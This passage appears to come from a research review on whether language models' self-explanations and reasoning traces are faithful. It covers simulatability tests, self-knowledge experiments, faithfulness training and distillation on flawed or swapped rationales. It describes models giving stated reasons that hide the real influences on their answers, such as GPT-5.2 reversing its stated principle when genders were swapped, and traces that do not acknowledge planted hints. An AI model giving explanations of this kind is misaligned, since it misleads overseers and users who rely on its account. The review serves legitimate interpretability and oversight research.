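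Researchers can stop observers from solving the task themselves by replacing category names with labels such as "Class_0". But an explanation can then score well just by revealing the names. Poché and colleagues tested an "explanation" that only matched each label to its real name, such as "surgeon". It outscored all the genuine explanations of the same type, even though it contained no information about how the classifier worked.

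In counterfactual simulation, an observer sees a question and the model's answer, with or without the explanation, and predicts the model's answer to a different but related question. This avoids the simplest leak, because the observer already has the original answer and gains nothing from an explanation that merely repeats it. Zaman and Srivastava's simulatability metric, which failed to distinguish faithful explanations from unfaithful ones, did not use a related question.

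### Eighteen models and 7,000 pairs of cases

In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) used counterfactual simulation to test 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. They wanted a test that would keep working as models improve, since newer models follow planted hints less often.

They took 1,000 pairs of cases from each of seven datasets. Six contain records about people, and the models had to predict heart disease, diabetes, the return of breast cancer, whether an employee would leave, income, or the outcome of a bank's marketing campaign. The seventh consists of dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should hit. In the first six, the two cases in a pair differed in at most two features, such as age and blood pressure, and both came from the real data, which avoids impossible cases. When the researchers tried an earlier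 method that changes one feature at a time, it produced a breast cancer patient in her thirties who had gone through menopause at 40 or later.

The model answered the first case and explained its answer, in random order. Five language models then predicted its answer to the second case, once without the explanation and once with it. Mayne and colleagues measured the improvement as a share of the largest improvement possible, which they call normalised simulatability gain:

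$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}$$

If an explanation raises accuracy from 70% to 80%, it closes a third of the gap to perfect prediction (0.10 / 0.30). A rise from 90% to 95% closes half the gap, so it scores higher even though the increase in accuracy is smaller.

The table shows results for the smallest and largest open models tested and for some of the closed ones. The last column gives the share of explanations for which all five predictors were wrong.

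| Model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Normalised gain | All five wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% | 15.1% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2% | 81.4% | 35.6% | 7.4% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 63.8% | 70.1% | 17.5% | 12.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 34.9% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5 nano | 69.5% | 79.5% | 32.8% | 8.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% | 7.7% |
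| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 72.0% | 79.5% | 26.8% | 8.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.6% | 82.4% | 30.8% | 5.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% | 7.8% |

Each of the 18 models wrote explanations that, on average, helped predict its behaviour. Gemma 3 4B, a small model, had the highest normalised gain, at 36.5%, ahead of every Claude, GPT and Gemini model. Only the very smallest models did much worse than the rest. More reasoning before the answer improved the result slightly for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and not at all for GPT-5.2.

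The subject mattered much more, with an average normalised gain of 42.8% on diabetes but only 6.0% on the self-driving car dilemmas. On those dilemmas, Gemma 3 12B had a normalised gain of −30.4%, so the predictors did considerably better without its explanations.

The researchers also had access to the Qwen models' full reasoning traces, which helped the predictors less than the explanations the models wrote for users. The traces were more than five times as long, so the useful parts may have been harder to find.

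### When every predictor is wrong

One of the dilemmas shows how an explanation can mislead. GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue, which would kill four men, and making it swerve, which would kill four women. It let the car continue, explaining that the numbers were equal and that its principle was not to take active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders, it chose to swerve and kill the men. Anyone relying on the stated principle would have predicted that it would let the car continue again. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same.

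Mayne and colleagues call an explanation egregiously unfaithful if all five predictors get the second case wrong after reading it. The rate of such explanations ranged from 5.8% to 15.1% among the ten models they tabulate. But their formal definition doesn't require any predictor to have been right without the explanation. Predictors were wrong in over a quarter of cases before they saw an explanation, so some of the explanations labelled egregiously unfaithful may have been unhelpful rather than misleading.

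A model's inconsistency explains part of the remaining error, since even a perfect account of its reasons can't predict random changes in its answers. To estimate how much, the researchers ran two of the models repeatedly. A predictor that knew the model's most common answer to every case would have reached a normalised gain of 77.8% for Qwen 3 32B and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B. The actual gains were about 35%, so most of the shortfall has some other cause.

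The researchers also looked for features that made misleading explanations more common. In the breast cancer data, all five predictors were wrong 1.83 times as often when the patients differed in whether they had received radiation therapy. In the income data, differences in race, sex or age had almost no effect. They conclude that the models mostly have trouble putting technical judgements into words, rather than hiding social bias. But an attribute that rarely changes a model's answer can't often make the predictors wrong, even if the model never mentions it. So this result is compatible with the hidden effect of religion in the loan experiment.

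### People gained confidence but little accuracy

Human readers may not benefit as much as these predictors did. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) had 28 people predict GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions. Each participant saw GPT-4's answer to a question, such as whether a cheetah could outrun a car, then predicted its answer to a follow-up, such as whether a cheetah could outrun a sports car.

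GPT-4's explanations raised people's accuracy in predicting it from 61.4% to 63.4%, a normalised gain of about 5%. With 700 predictions in each condition, a difference this small could easily be due to chance. Their average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. The explanations therefore made people feel they understood GPT-4 without making them much better at predicting it. Jacovi and Goldberg saw this danger in explanations that are plausible but not faithful.

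Participants did best when an explanation stated a rule that also applied to the follow-up question. They sometimes did worse when the explanation contained a persuasive detail that was irrelevant to the model's answer. One participant noted that the explanation compared mail carriers to people in more dangerous jobs, and inferred that the model would judge police officers to be in danger.

In the same study, language models gained far more from explanations. A weaker model's accuracy rose by about 30 points on average and a stronger one's by about 15. Some of this gain may have come from the models answering more often, because they had the option of responding that there was too little information to make a prediction. On the cases that people also judged, the language model's predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time. The fact that an explanation helps language models make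 predictions is therefore weak evidence that it would help a person.

### Swapping in an outsider's explanation

To test for self-knowledge, Mayne and colleagues replaced each model's explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer to the first case. The predictors' task stayed the same. The main comparison used the top three models from each family:

| Family | Gain with own explanation | Gain with outsider's explanation | Lead in percentage points (95% interval) | Outsider's gain as a share of own |
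|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 (2.1 to 3.8) | 91% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 (0.9 to 2.6) | 95% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 (3.5 to 5.0) | 88% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 (1.6 to 2.9) | 93% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 (1.8 to 3.6) | 92% |

In one case, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave. GPT-5.2 stressed the employee's short time at the company, while Claude cited a combination of low salary, junior position, age and education. The second employee in the pair had been there longer and was better educated. All five predictors correctly predicted GPT-5.2's answer about this second employee when given its own explanation, but all five were wrong when given Claude's.

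Mayne and colleagues interpret the lead as evidence of privileged self-knowledge, meaning that a model can report something about itself that an outsider could not learn from its inputs and outputs. The lead is statistically reliable in every family, but small. The percentages are shares of the remaining gap, which was a little under 30 points, so the lead amounts to roughly 0.5 to 1.2 extra correct predictions per 100.

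Another reading is that most of an explanation's predictive value doesn't depend on self-knowledge. Outsiders' explanations produced 88% to 95% of the gain, even though the models that wrote them had no access to the model under test. Both readings can be true. For example, an explanation of a heart disease prediction that mentions chest pain is useful mainly because most models treat chest pain as important, but a model's own explanation may add a little information specific to that model.

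### What the controls rule out

The researchers used explanations only from outsiders that had given the same answer as the model, because an explanation of the opposite answer would mislead the predictors. This makes the comparison fairer, but it excludes any case in which no outsider agreed with the model. In those cases, the model's reasons may be most unusual and its self-knowledge most helpful.

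A model's own explanations can lead even when it has no reasoning trace to consult, so access to a trace can't fully explain the lead. The Gemma 3 models don't write traces, and their own explanations led too. But their lead was the smallest, and it fell to 0.8 points when the researchers included every model instead of the top three in each family. A separate comparison, in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 swapped explanations, provides stronger evidence. With reasoning turned off, Claude's own explanations led by 3.4 points and GPT-5.2's by 8.9.

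The choice of predictors is less well controlled. According to the main text, the researchers excluded predictors from the same family as either the model under test or the outsider. According to the formulas in the appendix, they excluded only those from the same family as the model that wrote the explanation. If the formulas are right, a GPT predictor could help predict GPT-5.2's behaviour from Claude's explanation but not from GPT-5.2's own. Some predictors gain more from explanations than others, so this mismatch could shift a lead of two or three points in either direction.

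Also, each outsider had explained its own answer rather than the tested model's, and knew nothing about that model's behaviour. Nisbett and Wilson's observers were at least asked to guess someone else's behaviour. An outsider that had studied a few hundred of GPT-5.2's decisions might close the gap.

Even a lead that remained after all these controls would not show that a model had examined how it reached a particular answer. GPT-5.2 may generally treat a short time in a job as important, which could make it both predict that an employee will leave and cite that short time when it has to give a reason. In their own summary of the work, Mayne, Kang and colleagues raise the related possibility that models learned facts about themselves during training.

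### Models that learn to predict themselves

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, gave the outsider much more information. They trained Llama 3.1 70B to predict what it would do in hypothetical situations, such as the second character of its output. They then trained GPT-4o on the same number of examples of Llama's behaviour and tested both models on new kinds of prompt. Both had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

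Llama predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's correctly 31.8% of the time. Greater general ability can't explain Llama's advantage, because GPT-4o also predicted its own behaviour better (49.4%) than Llama predicted it (36.6%). With more training examples, GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at about 35%.

Binder and colleagues also changed GPT-4o's behaviour with further training, without telling it how its predictions about itself should change. Afterwards, its predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time, so it wasn't just repeating memorised facts about itself.

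They suggest that a model does this by self-simulation, internally working out what it would write and then reading off the property in question. This would explain why the models failed to predict properties of long outputs, such as whether a film review they wrote would be positive. It also makes the finding less relevant to explanations, because a model could simulate itself without knowing why it gives a particular answer.

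Llama predicted its own behaviour no better than GPT-4o did on the task closest to the hint experiments. Binder and colleagues trained both models to predict whether outside pressure, such as a user asking "Are you sure?", would change Llama's answer. Llama was right 74.5% of the time and GPT-4o 76.5%.

*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* found that a model had a large advantage over an outsider on what looks like a similar task. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B to predict whether its answer to a multiple-choice question would change if a hint were removed, and what the new answer would be. It got both parts right 83.4% of the time, compared with 58.1% for a Llama model trained on the same examples and 8.9% for Qwen before training.

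The two results may be compatible. Qwen could work out what it would answer without the hint by ignoring the hint and answering the question, which is self-simulation again. It could then compare that answer with the hinted one. Knowing its first answer would be much less help to a model in predicting whether it would stick to that answer under pressure.

### Close relatives as a fairer comparison

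*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) raises the objection that a model can predict its own behaviour better than another model can without introspecting, because models trained on different data may behave differently. A better comparison is with a model that behaves almost the same way. The study checked what models said about grammar and likely next words against the probabilities they assigned. When it compared similar models, it found no sign that a model had privileged access to its own probabilities.

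*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* also contains evidence that similarity matters. In another experiment, models learned to describe what patterns in Llama 3.1 8B's internal activity represented. Llama 3.1 8B itself scored 76.2 out of 100. Its predecessor, Llama 3 8B, which has very similar internals, scored 77.0, which is not significantly different. The less closely related Qwen3-8B scored 70.3.

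Mayne and colleagues did not swap in explanations from models of the same family, which made it harder for an outsider's explanation to match a model's own. If one Claude model's explanations predicted another Claude model's behaviour as well as that model's own explanations did, the advantage of self-explanations in their table would be evidence of similarity within model families rather than self-knowledge.

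In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026), three small models answered questions about Wikipedia passages, and GPT-5 mini predicted their answers to other questions about the same passages. Seeing Llama's step-by-step reasoning raised GPT-5 mini's share of exactly correct predictions by 24.0 points for Llama itself and by an average of 18.2 points for the other two models. About three-quarters of the benefit therefore carried over to models that hadn't written the reasoning.

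The type of explanation mattered much more than who wrote it. Justifications that Llama wrote after answering helped by only 3.2 points. Explanations from a program that identified the sentence in the passage that most influenced Llama's answer helped by 16.9 points, despite their stilted wording. When a language model rewrote this kind of evidence more fluently, the benefit fell to 1.7 points. In the earlier experiment with yes-or-no questions, however, step-by-step reasoning and justifications written after the answer helped language models about equally.

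Step-by-step reasoning may do well partly because it happens to answer the follow-up question. In one successful case, the predictor had to say how a model would answer a question about when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded. The reasoning it saw already included the fact that the passage didn't mention that office. Counterfactual simulation was supposed to prevent this kind of leak, and anyone who had read the passage carefully could have made the same observation.

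### Training models to write predictive reasoning

Developers can reward models for writing explanations that help predict their behaviour. Hase and Potts (2026) did this in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, mainly with GPT-OSS-120B and a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model. In the main version, the question contained a cue, such as the user's opinion about the answer. A second model, the simulator, was given the question, the reasoning trace and the answer, and predicted what the first model would have answered without the cue. The trace counted as faithful if the prediction was right.

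When the simulator predicted wrongly, the model rewrote its trace to say openly whether the cue had influenced it, and tried again up to ten times. Hase and Potts then trained the model towards the successful traces and away from the unsuccessful ones. They penalised the model only for giving the simulator the wrong impression of whether it had followed a cue, not for following one.

A model could catch every case of influence by always claiming to have followed the cue. To prevent this from looking like success, they scored results by the geometric mean of two rates:

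$$\text{G-mean} = \sqrt{\text{share of influenced answers detected} \times \text{share of uninfluenced answers cleared}}$$

A model that reported an influence on every answer would score zero, because it would never correctly identify an answer as uninfluenced. Training raised the score by 31 to 48 points across four sets of questions. On one set, which tested whether one sentence follows from another, the simulator detected 12% of influenced answers before training and 87% after, with false alarms below 3%. A simulator given only the answers didn't improve, so the improvement came from changes in the traces.

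In one example, a woman had eaten a doughnut that her husband was saving. The model had to say whether this was morally unacceptable, and the user suggested that it was not. Before training, the model agreed without mentioning the user's opinion as an influence. After training, it argued that eating the doughnut was unacceptable, then wrote that it would adjust its response to match the user's view, and did so.

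This trace accurately predicts the answer the model would give without the cue. But training may also have changed how the model reaches its answer. It now works out an independent answer in writing, then either keeps it or defers to the cue, which it may not have done before. If the process did change, the new trace could describe it faithfully without showing how the model reached its answers before training. The trace would still be useful for monitoring the trained model.

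The improvement generalised to cues that weren't used in training, but it was small for cues against an option, such as a comment marking it as incorrect. The Qwen model's score rose only from 53% to 57% for these cues, compared with 34% to 72% for cues in favour of an option. A trace might therefore show the simulator that the user favoured option A, but not that a comment had steered the model away from option B.

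Hase and Potts also trained models separately on ordinary related questions without cues. The simulator's accuracy then rose by only about two points, and not at all on a broad test of knowledge. On two of the four main sets of questions, the simulator improved by about as much when it couldn't see the trace, so the improvement came from the answers rather than the traces. Neither kind of training helped with the other kind of question. This suggests that the models learned how to report particular kinds of influence, not how to describe their reasons in general.

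Making answers more predictable is a legitimate goal in itself. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, treat faithful self-description as one kind of consistency, between what a model says about its behaviour and how it behaves. Developers can improve this consistency by changing either the descriptions or the behaviour to match the other. Both changes raise a simulatability score, but only changing the descriptions makes them better accounts of the behaviour the model already had.

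### Whether predicting behaviour is enough

Mayne and colleagues judge an explanation's faithfulness by whether it helps someone anticipate the model's answers to similar questions, and describe a normalised gain of 100% as perfect faithfulness. Researchers can apply this standard without looking inside the model. Unlike the requirement that the answer causally depend on the explanation, it also applies to explanations written after the answer.

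But the swap experiment makes it hard to treat prediction as faithfulness. If they were the same, Claude's reasons, which explain its own answer, would be about nine-tenths as faithful to GPT-5.2 as GPT-5.2's own reasons are. More plausibly, Claude's reasons help predict GPT-5.2's behaviour because the two models tend to respond to the same things.

An explanation can also help predict a model's behaviour while giving the wrong reason for it. Low salary and a junior position usually go together, so if GPT-5.2 relied on salary but cited the junior position, the error would seldom affect the predictions. Using only realistic cases makes the error harder to detect, because few of them separate the two features. An investigator sometimes needs the unrealistic cases that Mayne and colleagues avoided, such as an executive on a very low salary, to find out which feature mattered.

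Rare influences cause a similar problem. In the loan experiment, religion shifted the approval rate only slightly. An explanation that mentioned the applicant's finances but not religion could predict almost every decision, so the omission would barely lower its score. It would still misinform the applicants whose outcome depended on religion.

Faithful explanations can also fail the test if predicting the second answer requires information that the explanation didn't need to include. Suppose a model answers that a hummingbird weighs more than a pea and accurately explains that it compared their weights. To predict whether it thinks a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill, an observer would need to know how much it thinks a dollar bill weighs. Keeping the second case similar to the first reduces this problem, and the gain for Qwen 3 32B fell as the researchers allowed the cases to differ more.

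A prediction based on an explanation is most informative when it fails in a case the explanation clearly covers. GPT-5.2 said it would not take active measures, then took one when only the gender of the people involved changed. This shows, without any theory of the model's internal workings, that the stated principle was not the whole reason. A correct prediction supports the explanation much less, because an observer might have made the same prediction from an outsider's explanation or without any explanation.

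## What training on outside rationales shows

Developers often train a model, called the student, on rationales from elsewhere, usually a stronger model. The student then writes similar rationales. A student that writes "18 − 19" before its answer may have learned to subtract 19 from 18, or only that such text comes before answers.

### Rationales written backwards from the answer

Paying people to write large numbers of worked solutions is expensive. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, had a model write its own. They gave GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, a few worked examples and had it answer thousands of questions with known answers. They kept the rationales that ended in the right answer, fine-tuned the original model on them, and repeated the process with the improved model.

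The model learns nothing from this loop about questions it keeps getting wrong. For those, Zelikman and colleagues marked the correct option and asked the model for a rationale, a method they called rationalization. They removed the mark before training, so the data looked as if the model had found the answer unaided.

On commonsense questions, GPT-J scored 60.0% after training on answers alone, 68.8% after STaR without rationalization, and 72.5% with it. On grade-school mathematics, rationalization added only 0.6 points.

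These gains did not require good rationales. With five options, a bad rationale leads to the right answer by luck about a fifth of the time, and the filter keeps it. In some experiments, the researchers left the marks on the correct answers in part of the training data. One question in these experiments asked where Billy might have been when he bought coffee and waited for his wife to arrive from France. The model wrote that people wait for flights at airports and concluded, "Therefore, the answer is train station." It had apparently learned to give the marked answer regardless of the rationale.

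Developers still discard rationales that end in a wrong answer. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) describes this as part of the usual recipe for distillation, in which a teacher model writes the rationales. Developers also still use rationalization, under the name "reverse chain-of-thought generation", when they have good answers but no working.

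Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, measured how strongly a visible answer steers such a trace. For a question $Q$, an answer $A$ and a trace $R$ of $T$ tokens, they averaged how much seeing the answer reduces the model's uncertainty (entropy, $H$) about each next token:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\bigl[\,H(\cdot \mid Q, R_{<t}) - H(\cdot \mid Q, A, R_{<t})\,\bigr]$$

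The researchers then tried to prevent rationalisation by telling the model not to reveal the answer until the end. The trace shared slightly fewer words with the answer, but the steering score rose from 47.5 to 52.5 on their rescaled measure, so the instruction made rationalisation harder to see without preventing it.

Training on reverse traces can make a model perform worse. After such training, Qwen3-8B's score on competition mathematics fell from 70.0% to 33.3%. Peng and colleagues blame a confident style of reasoning that fails when the answer is unknown, but they note that the training data contained no comparable mathematics. They were comparing the trained model with the untrained one, not with a model trained on ordinary traces. On open-ended requests, they did compare the two kinds of training, and the model scored 44.0 with reverse traces and 45.2 with ordinary ones. Showing the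 teacher the answer may therefore harm performance much less than the mathematics result suggests.

### Following the written step or skipping it

*How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* gives exact definitions of two ways a student might use what it writes. The researchers trained small networks from scratch on two million chains such as

$$2 \times 9 - 19 \;\to\; 18 - 19 \;\to\; 96$$

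The arithmetic wraps around at 97, so −1 becomes 96. The question is $e_1$ and the written step is $e_2$. A model uses stepwise reasoning if its answer is always the correct result of $e_2$, whatever $e_1$ is. It uses skip-step reasoning if its answer is always the correct result of $e_1$, whatever $e_2$ is.

Both kinds of model answer 96 here. They agree on every chain with a correct step, so no number of correct chains can tell them apart. Changing 18 to 50 does, because 50 − 19 is 31:

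| Kind of reasoning | Answer after "18 − 19" | Answer after "50 − 19" |
|---|---|---|
| Stepwise | 96 | 31 |
| Skip-step | 96 | 96 |
| Mixed | 96 | Any number, about equally likely |

The last row is an idealised version of the mixed phase that some models pass through. A mixed model's answer would nearly always change after the edit, so a test that only counts changed answers would give it the same result as a stepwise model. Checking whether the answer is 31 would distinguish the two.

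The kind of reasoning a model learned depended on where its training data contained errors. The researchers put random numbers into some questions and some written steps, but kept the final answer correct for the original question. When errors are rarer in the questions than in the steps, the question is the better guide to the answer. The model eventually learned to skip steps when 1% of questions and 10% of steps had errors, but it stayed in the mixed phase when both rates were 10%.

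When the written steps contained no errors, answering from the written step and answering directly from the question both fit the training data perfectly, but the models learned to use the step. The researchers' explanation is that training favours the simpler rule, since answering from the step takes one operation and answering from the question takes two. They tested this with longer questions, for which skipping takes three operations. Models trained on those questions began to skip only when the steps contained more errors.

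Another experiment looked for skipping on questions with easily guessed answers, such as those that end in multiplication by 0. The paper contradicts itself about the direction of the result. The test doesn't suit these questions anyway. Any number times 0 is 0, so even a model that followed every step would give the same answer after an edit.

The usual filter removes wrong answers but keeps wrong steps that happened to end in right answers. That combination favoured skipping in these small networks, and would do the same in larger students if they behave similarly. Zelikman and colleagues had a similar problem when they sampled rationales more randomly. More of the right answers came with wrong reasoning, and on arithmetic the working that the model learned to write became nonsense.

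### Search traces from the wrong maze

Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, went further and trained models on traces that had nothing to do with the question. The task was to find a path through a 30 × 30 grid of open cells and walls. Each trace recorded a run of A*, a standard search algorithm, and listed each cell the algorithm considered with its distance from the start and estimated distance to the goal. A program can check every line of such a trace.

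The researchers trained models of about 380 million parameters from scratch on 500,000 mazes. One model learned from correct traces. Another learned from the same mazes and correct paths, but with each trace taken from a different maze. A third saw only the paths. These are the shares of new mazes they solved:

| Training data | Same kind of maze | Mazes with long corridors | Cave-like mazes with loops |
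|---|---|---|---|
| Paths only | 10.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Correct traces | 79.9% | 54.0% | 0.0% |
| Swapped traces | 83.3% | 52.6% | 11.7% |

The model trained on swapped traces never wrote a valid trace. It typically searched from the wrong cell or through a wall, then gave a correct path. With a different set of training mazes, the gap was larger, at 89.1% for swapped traces and 56.2% for correct ones. A rerun from another random starting point gave 86.8% and 64.9%.

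Training on correct traces did not guarantee consistency either. In about 8% of its responses across all the test mazes, the model in the table's second row wrote a valid search but then gave a different path from the one the search found.

It is unclear why an irrelevant trace helps so much. It may give the model extra computation, as filler can, or training on it may teach the model something about moving around a grid. When the researchers swapped only some of the traces, accuracy fell at first, then recovered as the swapped share approached 100%. They conclude that consistency matters more than correctness. But they compared separately trained models and did not edit the traces those models wrote, so the results don't show how much any particular path depended on the trace before it.

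Their test of a pretrained model, Qwen3-8B, is a reason not to generalise from the small ones:

| Fine-tuning data | Same kind of maze | Mazes with long corridors | Cave-like mazes with loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paths only | 99.7% | 78.2% | 61.5% |
| Correct traces | 100.0% | 99.3% | 53.4% |
| Swapped traces | 98.0% | 76.6% | 38.1% |

Valmeekam and colleagues describe these results as largely consistent with the earlier ones, because fine-tuning on swapped traces still led to far better scores than the 1.3% Qwen scored without fine-tuning. But fine-tuning on paths alone did at least as well as fine-tuning on swapped traces on all three kinds of maze. For the small models, an irrelevant trace was far better than none, but this did not hold for Qwen. Correct traces also had a clear advantage on the mazes with long corridors.

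### School mathematics with checkable steps

Some of the same researchers have since found a task on which the content of the traces matters a great deal. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) used computer-generated word problems for which a program can identify the quantities each step should use. They trained 124-million-parameter models on problems with up to 15 operations and tested them on problems with up to 23. Some training traces came from other problems, and in others the researchers scrambled the opening sentences into a single block.

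| Training traces | Up to 15 operations | Exactly 15 | 20 | 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100.0% | 98.8% | 83.3% | 58.0% |
| First 10% of sentences scrambled | 99.9% | 98.5% | 83.9% | 60.1% |
| First 30% of sentences scrambled | 98.6% | 74.9% | 43.5% | 27.8% |
| None | 87.6% | 24.7% | 18.0% | 17.7% |
| From other problems | 81.7% | 19.9% | 16.5% | 17.4% |

The model trained on other problems' traces got 82% of the familiar problems right, compared with 88% for a model trained without traces. Always answering zero would score about 15%. Most of the correct answers came on short problems, which a model can solve without writing anything down. On long problems, the model needs intermediate results, which a trace about another problem can't supply.

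The scrambled traces are better evidence that text can be useful without being readable. A model trained on traces with 30% of the sentences scrambled solved three times as many 15-operation problems as a model trained without traces, although none of its traces passed the checker. But a single jumbled block makes the whole trace fail, and a person could still follow the remaining sentences.

Even the model trained only on correct traces sometimes wrote invalid ones. The share of its correct answers that came with an invalid trace rose from 0.5% at 15 operations to 31.6% at 23. About half of those invalid traces at 23 operations looked valid until they were compared with the problem, and nearly all of these used the wrong quantities in some step. Puduppully and colleagues note that they measured validity, not faithfulness. A model might accurately write down a mistaken step that it actually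 used.

Pretrained student models can also give answers that don't follow from their written reasoning. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, fine-tuned small Llama and Qwen models on traces with the wrong facts but the right final answer. One test question was who else employed a man while he worked at Haigazian University, from 1965 to 1966. The Llama model cited his job at a Royal Air Force college in 1959, then correctly answered "History Museum of Armenia". The cited fact doesn't support that answer, so the model must have used the passage in the question, which makes this an example of skip-step reasoning in ordinary language.

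### What flawed rationales still teach

Filtering training traces for correct answers may matter less than developers assume. In *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026) had a Qwen model attempt 3,000 mathematics problems 16 times each and sorted the traces by whether the final answer was right. On mathematics tests, student models trained only on traces with wrong answers reached 97.7% of the accuracy of student models trained on traces with right answers.

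Yu and colleagues then tested the students on the training problems themselves. A 4-billion-parameter student improved by 21.5 percentage points on problems for which it had seen only wrong answers, so it wasn't just memorising answers. A student that had seen right answers improved by 23.3 points. They conclude that distillation mainly teaches a student how to organise what it already knows into a long solution. That fits their results, but a trace with a wrong answer may be sound apart from a single mistake. Such a trace is much closer to a correct solution than a search of another maze is.

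The style of a rationale also matters. *Shape of Thought* (2025) reports that model-written traces with wrong answers can be better training data than human-written solutions, and that rewording the human solutions to resemble the model's own text makes them more useful. In the blackmail experiments by Macar and colleagues, text also had more effect when it resembled what the model would write.

Some of the benefit of training on rationales doesn't depend on the student using its own rationale. *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (2026) describes an earlier study by Wadhwa and colleagues in which the gains from distillation persisted even when the rationale came after the answer. A student that answers first can't use a rationale it hasn't written yet, so the training must have improved its direct answers. Higher accuracy after such training is therefore no evidence that the student reasons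 as its rationales describe.

### Distilled models that rely on their traces

Better evidence comes from how a student model's answer develops as the model writes. Lewis-Lim and colleagues found that distilled models changed their initial answers after writing a trace far more often than other reasoning models did. Instruction-tuned models, which developers train to follow requests, changed theirs in only 25% of cases. The distilled models often corrected an initial mistake. They also started less certain, and their confidence in the final answer often jumped near the end of the trace.

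Lewis-Lim and colleagues take the late jump as a sign that the model needed the whole trace. A simpler possibility is that the last step often states the answer. The high rate of changed answers is also hard to interpret, because a student that has learned always to write before answering may be bad at answering immediately, and its first answer could be little more than a guess. Such a student depends on having a trace, but not necessarily on each argument in it. Instruction-tuned models often reached similar accuracy on these questions while changing their answers far less.

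In two of the smaller distilled models, confidence in a planted answer rose in much the same way whether or not the trace acknowledged the hint. So a reader could not have judged how much the trace was influencing the answer by checking whether it acknowledged the hint.

Two other studies differ on how much of the teacher's reasoning a student learns. In *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026), a small Llama model read its teacher's traces before and after distillation. Afterwards, its attention matched the teacher's more closely on which sentences were important. This suggests the student learned something about how to use the text, though attention doesn't show what a model does with a sentence. *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?* (2026) found that distilled models wrote about 2.4 times as much text per correct answer as before distillation. The researchers conclude that students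 copy the length of the teacher's traces without learning when length is useful.

### Dependence without the expected meaning

A model can need its trace even if it doesn't use the words as a reader would. *State over Tokens* (2025) argues that the text only has to contain something that later steps of the computation can use, and that its ordinary English meaning need not describe that use. In the arithmetic experiment, a stepwise model uses "50" as the number 50, just as a reader would. But the school mathematics model with scrambled opening sentences got far more from its trace than any reader could.

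Training on outside rationales teaches the student to produce the rationale and then the answer, but it doesn't guarantee that the two uses match. Relying on the rationale's content is the easiest way to produce both when the rationale is a good guide to the answer and the question is too hard to solve without intermediate steps. If the question is easy or the rationale's steps are unreliable, the student can learn to write the rationale and work out the answer without using it.

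Reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers does not ensure valid traces either. Fu and colleagues found that it made answers depend more on traces. When Valmeekam and colleagues applied it to one of their maze models, the share of mazes solved rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of correct solutions with a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. In their other model, validity hardly changed. These findings are compatible because the reward depends on the answer, so training can strengthen any text that helps the model reach the right answer, even if that text misdescribes the search.

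Researchers could test for a match directly by editing the traces that students write. One problem from Puduppully and colleagues asks how many organs are in a salt marsh with 21 manatees and 16 organs per manatee. The arithmetic wraps around at 23, so 21 × 16 = 336 becomes 14. If someone changed the 16 in the student's trace to 10, the student should answer 3 if it uses the number as a reader would, because 210 is 3 more than a multiple of 23. An answer of 14 would mean the student got the 16 from somewhere else, and any other answer would mean the edit affected the student in a way the trace doesn't explain.
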